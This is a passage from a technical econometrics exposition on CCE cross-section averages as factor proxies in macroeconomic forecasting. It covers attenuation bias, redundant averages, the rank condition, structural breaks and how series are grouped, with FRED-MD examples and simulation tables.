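Even ten series capture about 70 per cent of what the factor contributes, and the gains from further series diminish quickly if the errors are uncorrelated. The last column uses the best coefficient for correlated errors. Its values cannot fall below 0.17, so a slight correlation between all the errors can matter more than whether 30 or 200 series are averaged.

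Real panels can be noisier than this example. The first factor in FRED-MD explains 16 per cent of the variation in the panel. If that share were the same in every standardized series, each loading would be 0.4 in absolute value. If all the loadings were also positive and the remaining 84 per cent were independent noise, an average of 16 series, the typical block size, would miss about a quarter of the factor's contribution. The actual loss is probably larger, because some of the remaining variation comes from other factors and does not average out.

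Removing the attenuation makes forecasts worse, although a researcher who wants to know α would treat it as a bias and try to remove it. With ten series, using the unshrunk coefficient of 2 raises the extra error from 0.29 to 0.40 (fourth column of the table). When the latest average is unusually high, part of the reason is probably that the errors happen to be positive. An average of 1 would imply a factor value of 2 if there were no noise, but the best linear guess is 1.43. Least squares makes this adjustment without a separate estimate of the noise's size, because past averages contained the same kind of noise.

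The adjustment is right only if the noise at the forecast date is like the noise in the past. Statistical agencies publish some series later than others, so the latest average may cover only part of its block. Suppose a forecaster estimates the coefficient from averages of 30 series but has only ten of those series for the latest month, with the same average loading. The coefficient of 1.76 is then too large, and the extra error is 0.33, compared with 0.29 for a coefficient suited to ten series.

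Attenuation also explains the condition $\sqrt{T}/N \to 0$ in Karabiyik and Westerlund's theory. It changes $\bar\lambda b$ from α to κα, a difference of order 1/N, while the sampling error in the estimated coefficient is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. The ratio of the two is of order $\sqrt{T}/N$, so the condition makes the attenuation negligible relative to the sampling error. In the example with 16 series and 807 months, the attenuation is 0.2, while the standard error is only about 0.035 if the shocks have unit variance and are uncorrelated over time. A distribution centred on α would therefore describe the estimated coefficient badly, although the shrunken coefficient is better for forecasting.

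### When a known predictor is correlated with the factor

The known predictors, such as the target's current value, are often correlated with the factor, since a business cycle that drives future employment also drives employment today. When the average is noisy, a correlated predictor provides additional information about the factor in the regression.

Let w be a known predictor with unit variance and a correlation of c with the factor, and let its true coefficient be θ. With unit variances for the factor and the errors, the best coefficients are

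$$b_{\bar x} = \frac{\alpha}{\bar\lambda}\kappa_c, \qquad b_w = \theta + \alpha c(1-\kappa_c), \qquad \kappa_c = \frac{N\bar\lambda^2(1-c^2)}{N\bar\lambda^2(1-c^2)+1}$$

The multiplier $1-c^2$ appears because only the part of the factor that w does not explain helps to distinguish signal from noise in the average. With ten series, an average loading of 0.5 and a factor effect of 1, raising the correlation between the factor and w from 0 to 0.6 lowers the coefficient on the average from 1.43 to 1.23. The coefficient on w is then 0.23 above its true value. With 100 series, it is about 0.04 too high.

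The known coefficients θ therefore keep their original meaning only as the number of series goes to infinity. If w is the current value of the target, and the factor raises both w and the target's future value, an economist who reads the coefficient on w as a measure of persistence will overstate the persistence. But the change in the coefficients improves the forecast. With ten series, it lowers the extra mean squared error from 0.29 to 0.25.

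Pesaran wanted to estimate the slope itself. The same mechanism biases that estimate, so he had to show that the bias vanishes as the panel grows.

### One date, many dates and the worst date

The averaging error has a different size depending on whether we look at one date, at a sum over dates or at the largest error in the sample. A single forecast depends on the error at the latest date, but the regression coefficients depend on averages over time, and Pesaran's proofs separate two kinds:

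$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t\bar e_t = O_p\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{NT}}\Big), \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar e_t^2 = O_p\Big(\frac{1}{N}\Big)$$

A longer history reduces the first average because its positive and negative terms offset each other over time. The second average causes the attenuation. Its terms are squares, which are never negative and so cannot offset each other, and the attenuation therefore persists however long the history is.

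If the errors are normal and independent over time, the largest of 807 averaged errors is typically a little more than three standard deviations, which is about 0.8 for a block of 16 series, compared with a typical error of 0.25. Morico and Stauskas state the square-root rate for each fixed date, whereas Karabiyik and Westerlund state it uniformly over dates. The uniform statement is correct if it means that the same bound on the variance applies at every date. But the largest error need not be of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ when T also grows, because more dates give more chances of an extreme error.

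The growth of the largest averaging error with the number of dates makes no difference to a single forecast. It matters more in a theory of tests that compare forecasts over many dates. Morico and Stauskas develop such a theory and derive bounds that hold across all dates, but they assume that the effect of the factors shrinks as the history lengthens. With stationary factors, their bound on the direct effect of the averaging error is of order $T^{-1/4}N^{-1/2}$. If the errors are normal, the extra $T^{-1/4}$ shrinks faster than the largest error grows.

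The new error at each date also complicates checks for weak dependence. A natural check is to remove the averages from the series and test whether the residuals are still correlated. Juodis and Reese (2019), in *The Incidental Parameters Problem in Testing for Remaining Cross-section Correlation*, show that Pesaran's CD test, which adds up the correlations between all pairs of series, fails when researchers use it this way. In the simplest case, every series has a loading of one and the researcher subtracts the average at each date. The residuals then add up to zero at every date, which makes them slightly negatively correlated even if the original errors are independent.

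Each correlation is tiny, but the test sums them over all pairs and scales the total by $\sqrt{T}$. With 807 months the statistic would be about −20, while values beyond ±1.96 normally count as evidence of correlation. Juodis and Reese find the same problem after CCE estimation. They propose giving the series random weights of plus or minus one before summing the products of their residuals. This removes the systematic part and makes the test valid again.

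### Blocks with very few series

Despite the square-root rate, the error can be large for a block of only four series, such as the stock market block in FRED-MD. With unit variances, an effect of 1 and an average loading of 0.5, an average of four series misses half of the factor's contribution, and a single series misses 80 per cent. Under the same assumptions, an average of the 27 series in the largest category of Karabiyik and Westerlund's data would miss 13 per cent.

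A small block of series can also limit the gain from enlarging another block. In the earlier example, the output average is $f_1 + 0.5f_2$, the price average is $0.2f_1 + f_2$ and the target depends on $f_1 - 0.5f_2$. Suppose every series also has an independent error of unit variance, and the factors are uncorrelated with unit variances. With 16 output series and 20 price series, the extra mean squared error is 0.14. With only four price series it is 0.29, and enlarging the output block from 16 series to 1,000 reduces it only to 0.22. Separating the two factors requires the price average, and adding output series does not make that average less noisy.

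Karabiyik and Westerlund treat the smallest averages as known factors. This can be reasonable if the observed series itself predicts the target, as consumption might, because the series then belongs among the known predictors in w. If the series is only a noisy measure of something else, treating it as known does not remove the noise. The regression contains the same columns of data either way, so the point forecast stays the same and least squares still shrinks the coefficient. The calculated uncertainty does change, because a formula that treats the average as a known factor leaves out its averaging error.

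## What happens when there are more averages than factors?

Large macroeconomic databases usually supply more averages than there are factors. FRED-MD supplies eight, and the older US dataset that Karabiyik and Westerlund used supplies 14. EA-MD-QD, a newer database for the euro area and its main member countries, sorts 118 series into 11 blocks, according to Morico and Stauskas. Estimates of the number of factors are mostly lower and depend heavily on the method. In *Tests of Equal Forecasting Accuracy for Nested Models with Estimated CCE Factors*, Stauskas and Westerlund settled on two, while a later study with less conservative criteria found seven on average. Stock and Watson chose seven for the older dataset, but their criteria barely distinguished between the numbers from six to ten.

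Because r is so uncertain, a forecaster can hardly ensure that m equals r, and having too many averages is safer than having too few. Econometricians call the m − r surplus averages redundant, but the term doesn't single out particular averages. If two averages both respond to a single factor, one is redundant, but it could be either.

### A matrix that becomes singular

Least squares computes the coefficients by inverting the second-moment matrix of the regressors, which contains their average squares and cross-products. Leaving out the known predictors, this matrix is approximately

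$$S \approx \bar\Lambda'\Sigma_f\bar\Lambda + \frac{1}{N}\Sigma_e$$

when T is large. Here $\Sigma_f$ is the second-moment matrix of the factors and $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance matrix of $\sqrt N\,\bar e_t$. The first term has m rows and columns but only rank r, because only r factors generate it. The second term has full rank but vanishes as N grows. If m exceeds r, S therefore approaches a singular matrix, which has no inverse. Karabiyik, Reese and Westerlund (2017), in *On the role of the rank condition in CCE estimation*, pointed out that the literature on CCE had not properly accounted for this.

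The simplest case has one factor with unit variance and two blocks of N series. Every loading is one, and the errors are independent with unit variance:

$$\bar x_{1,t} = f_t + \bar e_{1,t}, \qquad \bar x_{2,t} = f_t + \bar e_{2,t}$$

The second-moment matrix of the two averages has 1 + 1/N on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. As N grows, the diagonal entries also approach 1, and the two averages become impossible to tell apart. With N = 30, the inverse has 15.2 on the diagonal and −14.8 elsewhere, and the magnitudes of these entries grow roughly in proportion to N.

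The entries of the inverse therefore grow without bound as data accumulate, but the regression still works because the large entries cancel in the part of the calculation that involves the factor. The factor enters both averages equally, so its contribution depends on the sum of each column of the inverse, which is 0.49. Fan and Liao prove a general version of this result for averages with weights fixed in advance. The inverse can grow as fast as N, but once it is multiplied on both sides by the average loadings, it converges with an error of order 1/T + 1/N. They note that earlier authors were right to claim that CCE does not require knowing the number of factors, but that the proof is not straightforward. The usual shortcut, replacing the inverse of S with the pseudo-inverse of its limit, fails because the difference between the two does not vanish.

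### Separating the factors from the noise

Karabiyik and Westerlund deal with the singularity by changing variables. Order the averages so that the first r of them together respond to every factor. Call these $\bar x_{a,t}$ and the remaining m − r averages $\bar x_{b,t}$, and split the loadings and errors in the same way, so that $\bar\Lambda_a$ is an invertible r × r matrix. Then form two new sets of variables:

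$$g_t = (\bar\Lambda_a')^{-1}\bar x_{a,t} = f_t + (\bar\Lambda_a')^{-1}\bar e_{a,t}$$

$$d_t = \bar x_{b,t} - \bar\Lambda_b' g_t = \bar e_{b,t} - \bar\Lambda_b'(\bar\Lambda_a')^{-1}\bar e_{a,t}$$

The first line solves the first $r$ averages for the factors, as when $m = r$. The second line uses that solution to predict the other averages and subtracts the predictions from them. This removes the factors and leaves only averaged noise. In the example, $g_t$ is the first average and $d_t$ is the second average minus the first, which equals $\bar e_{2,t} - \bar e_{1,t}$.

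This step, the rotation, does not yet remove the singularity, because the variance of $d_t$ shrinks to zero at rate 1/N. The second step therefore multiplies $d_t$ by $\sqrt N$. In the example, $d_t$ has a variance of 2/N, so $\sqrt N\,d_t$ has a variance of 2 whatever the size of the blocks. Its covariance with $g_t$ is $-1/\sqrt N$, which goes to zero. The second-moment matrix of the new variables thus approaches a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, which has an ordinary inverse.

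The forecaster never carries out these steps, and could not without knowing the average loadings. The steps would not change the forecast anyway, because the transformation is invertible. The transformation is useful because it shows that, when m exceeds r, the regression is equivalent to one on r noisy versions of the factors and m − r series of pure noise.

### Why the regression uses the noise

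Pure noise would normally get a coefficient near zero. Here it usually doesn't, because the noise in $d_t$ is correlated with the noise in $g_t$. In the example, a high value of $\bar e_{2,t} - \bar e_{1,t}$ suggests that $\bar e_{1,t}$ is low, and therefore that the first average understates the factor. The best correction adds half of the difference:

$$\bar x_{1,t} + \tfrac12(\bar x_{2,t} - \bar x_{1,t}) = \tfrac12(\bar x_{1,t} + \bar x_{2,t})$$

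Each average gets half the weight. The variance of the noise falls from 1/N to 1/(2N) because twice as many series contribute to the estimate of the factor.

The general formula follows the same logic. With enough data, the coefficients on the redundant averages approach

$$c = -\mathrm{Var}(d_t)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(d_t,\ \alpha'(\bar\Lambda_a')^{-1}\bar e_{a,t}\big)$$

The variance and the covariance are both of order 1/N, so their ratio does not shrink as the blocks get larger. In the example, c is α/2. If the second block had loadings of 0.5 instead of 1, and α were 1, the coefficients on the two averages would approach 0.8 and 0.4. These are the Moore–Penrose values from the earlier example without noise, and they are the best pair here because the noise is independent and has equal variance.

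Karabiyik and Westerlund describe the estimated coefficients on the redundant averages as inconsistent because the true values are zero in their formulation. This description depends partly on which averages are treated as redundant. If the two averages in the example swapped places, the other coefficient would have a true value of zero. They also write that the limit differs from zero whenever the factors matter for the target, which is slightly too strong. If an average does not respond to the factors and its noise is unrelated to that of the other averages, its estimated coefficient converges to zero.

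The coefficients converge only if T grows faster than N. The division of weight between the averages is estimated from the variation in $d_t$, which shrinks as the blocks get larger. In the example, with unlimited series the two averages would be identical and the data could not determine the division. If the shocks to the target have unit variance and α is 1, the coefficient on the second average has a standard error of about $\sqrt{N/(2T)}$ around its limit of 0.5. With 16 series per block and 807 months, the standard error is 0.10. With 30 series and 200 months it is 0.27, and with 200 series and 50 months it is 1.41, so weights such as 2 and −1 would not be surprising.

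Such weights look alarming, but they do little damage to the forecast. The regression estimates the sum of the two coefficients accurately, with an error of order $1/\sqrt T$. A mistake in dividing the sum matters only to the extent that the averages differ at the forecast date, and their typical difference is $\sqrt{2/N}$. Multiplying this by the standard error gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{2T}}\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt T}$$

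N cancels. Large blocks make the coefficients less precise and the averages more alike, and the two effects offset each other exactly.

Under their usual condition that $\sqrt T/N$ goes to zero, Karabiyik and Westerlund prove in general that redundant averages do not stop the forecast from converging to the conditional mean or slow its convergence. The coefficients on the known predictors also remain consistent. The standard estimate of the forecast's variance becomes inconsistent, although under further conditions the resulting intervals are too wide rather than too narrow.

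### When a redundant average pays for itself

In the limit, redundant averages can reduce the error from estimating the factors but cannot increase it. The regression uses the noise series to predict the noise in $g_t$, and the remaining noise cannot have a larger variance than the original noise. But each extra coefficient adds about 1/T times the variance of the shock to the mean squared forecast error.

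When the loadings, variances and factor effect in the example all equal one, the second average removes about 1/(2N) from the mean squared forecast error and adds about 1/T. With 30 series per block (N = 30) and 200 dates (T = 200), it removes about 0.017 and adds 0.005, so the forecast improves. With 200 series per block and 50 dates, it removes only 0.0025 and adds 0.02, so the forecast gets worse. The two effects cancel when T is twice N.

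Karabiyik and Westerlund's simulations test this. In one design, a single factor drives one block, whose loadings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Another design adds a second block with loadings between 0 and 0.5. The factor effect and the variances are again one. Because the second block responds only half as strongly to the factor, adding its average should reduce the variance from averaging from 4/N to 3.2/N. The addition should therefore reduce forecast error overall once T exceeds about 1.25 times N. Each cell of the table gives the mean squared gap between the forecast and the conditional mean over 5,000 simulated samples, first for one average and then for two.

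| | N = 30 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 30 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.11, 0.12 | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.08, 0.11 |
| T = 50 | 0.11, 0.09 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.06 |
| T = 100 | 0.09, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.03, 0.04 |
| T = 200 | 0.08, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.03 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.02, 0.02 |

The pattern fits the theory well. The second average hurts in every cell where N exceeds T and makes no visible difference where they are equal. It helps in all but one of the cells where T exceeds N, and in that one the results are the same to two decimals. The largest loss, 0.03 with 200 series and 30 dates, is about what estimating one extra coefficient from 30 observations should cause.

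FRED-MD's long history and small blocks favour including more averages. If a single factor moved all its blocks equally, going from m to m + 1 averages would lower the expected squared error by about 1/(Nm(m + 1)) and raise it by 1/T. With 16 series per block (N) and 807 months (T), the seventh average would still be worth including, but the eighth would not. With eight averages and two factors, the six surplus coefficients would add less than 1 per cent of the shock variance to the expected squared error, even if the redundant averages did not help.

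Surplus averages matter more when the sample is short. Karabiyik and Westerlund's first forecast used 100 months of data. With that sample, using all 14 averages if there were seven factors would have added about 7 per cent of the shock variance to the mean squared forecast error. They selected averages with an information criterion that penalizes each additional coefficient, and kept a mean of 2.25 per target.

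The gain in the example comes from using more series, not from having more averages. Merging the two blocks into one average of 2N series would reduce the noise by the same amount without an additional coefficient, but the forecaster would have to know that both blocks respond equally strongly to the same factor. With separate averages, the weights can be estimated in the regression, but the additional coefficient adds estimation error of 1/T.

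A redundant average can help even if it does not respond to the factor at all, so a forecaster who judges a block only by how closely it follows the factor may discard a useful one. Suppose the second block has an average loading of zero, but its averaged noise has the same variance as the first block's and a correlation of 0.5 with it. The regression then subtracts half of the second average from the first, which removes a quarter of the noise variance.

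### Why panel regressions are different

In a panel regression, redundant averages can bias the estimate that the researcher cares about. With k regressors there are k + 1 averages, counting that of the dependent variable, and these can easily outnumber the factors. De Vos and Stauskas (2024), in *Cross-section bootstrap for CCE regressions*, address the resulting problem for Pesaran's pooled estimator of a common slope β. The working-paper version, *Bootstrap Improved Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions with CCE* (2021), gives the distribution of the estimate when N and T grow and T/N approaches a constant τ:

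$$\sqrt{NT}\,(\hat\beta - \beta) \to \mathcal N(0, V) + \sqrt\tau\,B$$

One part of the constant B arises whenever averages are used in place of factors, and another arises only if the averages outnumber the factors. The second part can add to the first or partly offset it. The bias disappears from the limit only if τ is zero, meaning that N grows faster than T, but in macroeconomic panels T is often at least as large as N. If the bias is as large as one standard error, a test that should reject a true hypothesis 5 per cent of the time rejects it about 17 per cent of the time.

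The extra bias arises because each unit's own errors make up a share 1/N of the averages. The noise series $d_t$ is therefore slightly correlated with each unit's regressors and with the error in that unit's equation. Controlling for $d_t$ creates a small correlation between the regressors and the error, even if there was none before. The effect on a single unit is tiny, but it does not cancel out across units.

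The forecasting theory rules out this overlap by assuming the shocks to the target are independent of the idiosyncratic errors in the panel. The noise in the redundant averages then has a mean of zero at the forecast date and is unrelated to the shocks, so its nonzero coefficient affects the variance of the forecast without biasing it. The assumption is less plausible when the target also belongs to one of the blocks, as industrial production does in FRED-MD. The forecasting regression does at least pair each average with a later outcome, whereas a panel regression pairs it with an outcome from the same date.

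The two regressions also differ in precision, so a bias of the same order matters more in the panel. Dividing the panel result by $\sqrt{NT}$ shows that the bias in the slope is of order $1/N$, like the attenuation in a forecasting regression. But the panel has $NT$ observations instead of $T$, so its standard error is much smaller. Relative to the standard error, the bias is of order $\sqrt{T/N}$ in the panel and $\sqrt{T}/N$ in the forecasting regression. With 100 units or series and 100 dates, these ratios are 1 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

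De Vos and Stauskas's results for slopes that differ between units support this explanation. The standard error of the average slope is then of order $1/\sqrt N$, much larger than before, and the bias no longer appears in the limiting distribution.

A long history relative to N therefore gives a forecaster enough data to weight redundant averages well, but it makes the bias in a pooled panel estimate harder to ignore. *On Selection of Cross-Section Averages in Non-stationary Environments* (Ditzen and Stauskas, 2025) gives reasons in both settings to match the number of averages to the number of factors, although the methods for choosing which averages to keep also have weaknesses.

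De Vos and Stauskas explain that panel researchers cannot simply calculate the bias and subtract it, because they would need to know whether the averages outnumber the factors, and no consistent estimator exists for the average loadings in the formula. They propose a bootstrap instead. The researcher draws units at random with replacement, keeping each unit's complete history, and re-estimates the slope in each artificial panel. The average difference between these estimates and the original one measures the bias. With redundant averages, however, this procedure overestimates the bias and therefore corrects too much. Leaving out the average of the dependent variable solves the problem without losing precision in large samples, provided that the averages of the k regressors alone reflect all the factors.

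## When do the averages miss a factor, and how should the series be grouped?

The averages can serve as proxies for the factors only if the r × m matrix of average loadings, $\bar\Lambda$, has rank r. Under this rank condition, every movement of the factors changes at least one average. If a movement leaves all the averages unchanged, the regression cannot detect it, however long the history and however large the blocks.

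### Three ways to fail

Suppose there are two factors. Each matrix below is a possible $\bar\Lambda'$, with a row for each block and a column for each factor:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{too few averages}}\qquad \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.2 & 0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{loadings cancel}}\qquad \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{proportional blocks}}$$

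If the only average equals $f_1 + 0.5f_2$, its loadings have rank one, and the average does not change when the first factor rises by one and the second falls by two. Juodis and Reese note that when the rank condition fails, the averages identify only fewer combinations of the true factors than there are factors.

The averages miss $f_2$ when positive and negative loadings on it cancel within every block. They also fail to separate the two factors when the blocks' average loadings are proportional. For example, if the second block's average loadings are twice the first's, the second average is twice the first, apart from noise. Having two averages for two factors therefore doesn't guarantee that the averages capture both.

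The loss of forecast accuracy depends on the target. Suppose the only average is $f_1 + 0.5f_2$, there is no noise, and the factors are uncorrelated with unit variance. The average predicts a target driven by $2f_1 + f_2$ perfectly, but it captures only 36 per cent of the variance of $f_1 - 0.5f_2$ and none of the variance of $f_1 - 2f_2$. The rank condition guarantees that the averages work for every target. Someone forecasting one series needs them to work only for that series, but doesn't know in advance which combination of factors matters. In *Tests of Equal Forecasting Accuracy for Nested Models with Estimated CCE Factors*, Stauskas and Westerlund describe the worst case, in which only one of two factors is useful and the only average depends on the other. No test based on that average can find the useful factor.

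Near failures are probably more common than exact ones. If the last entry of the proportional matrix is changed from 1 to 1.1, the rank rises to two, and without noise the forecaster could recover the second factor from $\bar x_2 - 2\bar x_1 = 0.1f_2$. But with 16 series per block and independent errors of unit variance, the noise in this difference has a variance of 0.31, while the signal has a variance of 0.01. Each block would need 500 series for the two variances to be equal.

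The averages come closer to missing a factor as ν, the smallest singular value of $\bar\Lambda$, approaches zero. ν is the smallest response of the averages to a unit-length movement of the factors. With several factors, $N\nu^2$ replaces the effective dimension, and Fan and Liao require it to grow without limit. If the factors are uncorrelated with unit variance and the errors are independent with unit variance, the averages miss a share $1/(1+N\nu^2)$ of the variance of the combination of factors they reveal least. With 16 series per block, this share is about an eighth in the earlier example with output and price blocks, and 98 per cent in the nearly proportional one.

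### Loadings that average to zero

Juodis and Weidner (2026), in *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects*, give a counterexample in which the averages cannot control for a factor. Apart from constants for each unit, the outcome and the regressor are

$$y_{i,t} = \lambda_i f_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}, \qquad z_{i,t} = \lambda_i f_t + v_{i,t}$$

All the terms are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The regressor has no effect on the outcome, so the correct slope is 0. Because the loadings average to zero, the averages do not control for the factor, and $\lambda_i f_t$ stays in both equations. The covariance between the outcome and the regressor is then 1 and the variance of the regressor is 2, so the CCE estimate tends to 1/2.

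The value 1/2 is exact when the loadings cancel completely. If the loadings are instead random draws around zero, their average over N series has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$, the same order as the averaged error. Adding series to the block therefore shrinks the signal and the noise at the same rate. The averages retain a share of the factor that varies across panels but does not grow with N. If the loadings and errors have unit variance and the history is long, the expected share is 34 per cent for one average and 66 per cent for three.

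This partial survival fits the simulations in which Morico and Stauskas test whether averages improve a forecast. The simulations use one factor and three blocks. Designs 2 and 9 differ only in the mean of the loadings, which is one in design 2 and zero in design 9. The table gives the percentage of samples in which the test indicates that the factor helps. The false detections come from the cases in design 2 where the factor has no effect on the target.

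| N and T | False detections | Mean loading 1 | Mean loading 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 50 | 25.1 | 59.7 | 37.9 |
| 100 and 100 | 19.0 | 80.7 | 32.9 |
| 200 and 200 | 13.6 | 86.5 | 33.2 |
| 500 and 500 | 8.9 | 94.5 | 31.7 |

With a mean loading of zero, the detection rate stays between 32 and 40 per cent at every sample size Morico and Stauskas tried, so more data do not make detection reliable. The rate is still well above that of false detections in the larger samples, so the averages seem to retain some information about the factor. Morico and Stauskas warn against relying on the test in this design.

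### Mean against variance

Principal components can find a factor whose loadings average to zero. The reason lies in how the loadings on a single factor enter each method:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\lambda_i^2 = \bar\lambda^2 + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\lambda_i-\bar\lambda)^2$$

The left side measures how much the factor contributes to the variance of the series, and principal components depend on it. A plain average depends only on $\bar\lambda^2$. Suppose 50 standardized series have a loading of 0.7 and another 50 a loading of −0.7. The factor explains 49 per cent of the variance of every series, so it is easy to find with principal components, but it cancels out of the average.

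Suppose that all 100 series have a loading of 0.1 and errors of unit variance. The factor explains about 1 per cent of the variance of each series but half the variance of their average, because the loadings add up while the errors largely cancel. Principal components do worse if the history is short. The factor raises the largest eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix from 1 to 2, but with 100 months of data, noise alone produces a largest sample eigenvalue of about 4.

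In *Linear Regression with Common Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Chen and Freeman (2026) summarize what is known about principal components in such cases. Onatski (2012) showed that principal components are inconsistent when the factors' eigenvalues are not clearly larger than the largest eigenvalues produced by noise. Bai and Ng (2023) showed that principal components can still work when factor strength grows only like $N^a$, for any exponent $a$ between zero and one.

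Fan and Liao's bound on the forecast error gives a parallel result for averages. If the average loadings shrink like $N^{-(1-a)/2}$, where a = 1 is the ordinary case, the averaging error is of order $N^{-a/2}$. When the loadings are random around zero, a = 0 and the error no longer shrinks as N grows. Fan and Liao also work out when a standard method based on eigenvalue ratios can determine the number of factors. That method needs T to grow faster than $N^{1-a}$, which means a long history when factors are weak, while the averages need no such condition.

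Their theorem requires the largest and smallest singular values of $\bar\Lambda$ to shrink at the same rate, so it does not cover a panel with one strong factor and one weak one. A macroeconomic panel may well have this mix.

### When the loadings change

The loadings may also change over time, for example when a central bank starts to set interest rates differently. Enough averages can absorb such a break even if the forecaster doesn't know when it happened. Suppose that the loadings change from $\Lambda_{1,i}$ to $\Lambda_{2,i}$ at date B. Let $g_{1,t}$ equal $f_t$ before the break and zero afterwards, and let $g_{2,t}$ equal zero before the break and $f_t$ afterwards. Then

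$$x_{i,t} = \Lambda_{1,i}'g_{1,t} + \Lambda_{2,i}'g_{2,t} + e_{i,t}$$

If the loadings on r factors change once, the panel can be rewritten as one with constant loadings and 2r factors. The rank condition then requires the matrix that stacks the old and new average loadings to have rank 2r, which takes at least 2r averages.

In an example with one factor and two blocks, the average loadings are 1 and 0.5 before the break and 0.5 and 1 after it. Ignoring noise, two thirds of the sum of the two block averages equals the factor in both periods. If the loadings instead double from 1 and 0.5 to 2 and 1, no fixed pair of coefficients recovers the factor in both periods. The method therefore fails when a break changes the loadings of all blocks in the same proportion, however many averages there are.

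With d breaks there are d + 1 periods and (d + 1)r factors. Morico and Stauskas give the number as 2d × r, which is correct for one break but too high for more. The eight averages in FRED-MD could absorb one break if r is at most four, and up to three breaks if r is two. They could not absorb any if r is seven.

The two papers on tests differ on when the break may happen. Stauskas and Westerlund require it to fall inside the sample used for the first estimation. Their test statistics have non-standard distributions, so critical values must be simulated, which would be impossible if a later break changed the variance at an unknown date. They also show that very small breaks, which shrink at rate 1/T, do no harm. Morico and Stauskas allow a large break at any date because the terms it affects vanish from their statistics in large samples. Both papers require the stacked loadings to have full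 rank.

This freedom concerns the validity of a test, but the break date still matters for a forecast. In the example with coefficients of two thirds, a regression on pre-break data would converge to coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4 if the noise in the two averages is independent and equally large. Just after the break, these coefficients give only 0.8 times the factor. The estimates approach the right pair only once the sample includes enough data from the new period.

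Morico and Stauskas also simulate a break, but their design does not satisfy their rank condition in large panels. The mean loading of every block rises from 1 to 2 halfway through the sample, so the change is proportional. The test still detects the factor in 90 per cent of samples when N and T are 200, slightly more often than without a break. This is plausible because the averages still follow the factor, and do so more strongly after the break.

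Forecasts can be poor even when the detection rate is high. Right after the loadings double, the old coefficient makes the factor's contribution twice as large as it should be, an error as large as that from omitting the factor. At the end of the sample, when half the data come from before the change and half from after it, the forecast still overstates the contribution by 20 per cent, ignoring noise.

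Stauskas and Westerlund tested FRED-MD for breaks, using the test of Chen, Dolado and Gonzalo (2014), and found no evidence against constant loadings, even at the 10 per cent level. But their data end in March 2020, so the result provides almost no evidence about the pandemic. The test also covers only the loadings. If the factors' effect on the target changes, extra averages that respond to the same factors do not help.

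### Choosing the signs

The labour market block includes both unemployment, which rises in recessions, and employment, which falls, so a plain average partly cancels their common movement. Suppose that 23 of the block's 31 series have a loading of 0.6 on the business cycle factor and the other eight have a loading of −0.6. Suppose also that the factor and the errors each have unit variance and that the errors are independent. The average loading is then 0.29, and the average leaves 28 per cent of the factor's variance unexplained. If the forecaster first multiplies the eight series by −1, the average loading rises to 0.6 and the unexplained share falls to 8 per cent.

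The safest way to choose the signs is from economic knowledge, before looking at the data. Fan and Liao's theory requires the weights to be independent of the idiosyncratic errors, and signs chosen from the same data violate this. For example, if a forecaster has 100 months of data on 31 series of pure noise and gives each series the sign of its sample correlation with the target, the average of the signed series will have a correlation of about 0.4 with the target in that sample, although it is useless for prediction. A forecaster can instead estimate the signs from an earlier period that the regression does not use.

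With several factors, one set of signs may not be enough. If half of a block responds to $f_1 + f_2$ and the other half to $f_1 - f_2$, the plain average captures only $f_1$. Flipping the signs of the second half gives an average that captures only $f_2$. The forecaster needs both averages or, equivalently, a separate average for each half.

### Weights other than blocks

Fan and Liao's weighted averages, which they call "diversified projections", extend this idea to any set of weights fixed in advance. The weights must be bounded, no set of weights may be a combination of the others, and the average loadings under these weights must satisfy the rank condition. Block averages are a special case in which the weights are zero outside one block. Fan and Liao suggest four sources of weights:

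- **Characteristics of the series.** If a company's size influences how its share price responds to the market, size can serve as a weight.
- **Loadings from an earlier period.** The forecaster estimates them by principal components on old data and applies them to recent data. This works if the old and new loadings are correlated, even if they are not the same.
- **The first observation.** The values of the series at an initial date contain their loadings, mixed with noise, so a transformation of them can supply weights if that date is independent of the later data.
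- **Fixed patterns of plus and minus one.** These come from Walsh–Hadamard matrices, which statisticians use to design experiments. With four series, the patterns are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

The fixed patterns require no information about the loadings, but for the same reason they can miss a factor. If a pattern of signs is unrelated to the loadings, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and the weighted average loading is only of order $1/\sqrt N$, as with random loadings around zero. Fan and Liao argue that using more averages than factors makes it unlikely that too many of them miss the factors.

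Using more averages than factors helps. With a single factor and loadings and errors of unit variance, eight averages with random signs would retain about 86 per cent of the factor on average. But this share does not rise with N, so random signs do not satisfy the condition that $N\nu^2$ grows. The plain average of a block of economically similar series has an advantage here, because the similarity is informative about the loadings.

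### Given blocks or clusters

A good grouping puts series with similar loadings together and keeps the average loadings of different groups far from proportional. Suppose that 20 series have loadings of 1 and 0.2 on two factors, and another 20 have loadings of 0.2 and 1. Grouping them by type satisfies the rank condition comfortably. If the forecaster divides the 40 series into two groups at random, both averages will have loadings near 0.6 on both factors, and the factors will be hard to separate.

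The categories in a database are a reasonable guess at such a grouping, but nobody designed them for this purpose. Production and employment may respond to the same shocks in almost the same way, which would make the output and labour averages nearly proportional. The price block may combine oil and service prices that respond differently to a supply shock.

The alternative is to let the data determine the groups. Stauskas and Westerlund first considered k-means clustering, in the version of Bonhomme and Manresa (2015), which puts series that move alike into the same group. It assumes that all series in a group respond identically to the group's factor and do not respond to any other. Stauskas and Westerlund used an extension by Ando and Bai that allows more general loadings. On FRED-MD, the clusters gave weaker evidence of predictive value than the eight given blocks. Stauskas and Westerlund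 explain that clustering and principal components both minimize a sum of squares, so the clusters largely reproduced the first two principal components.

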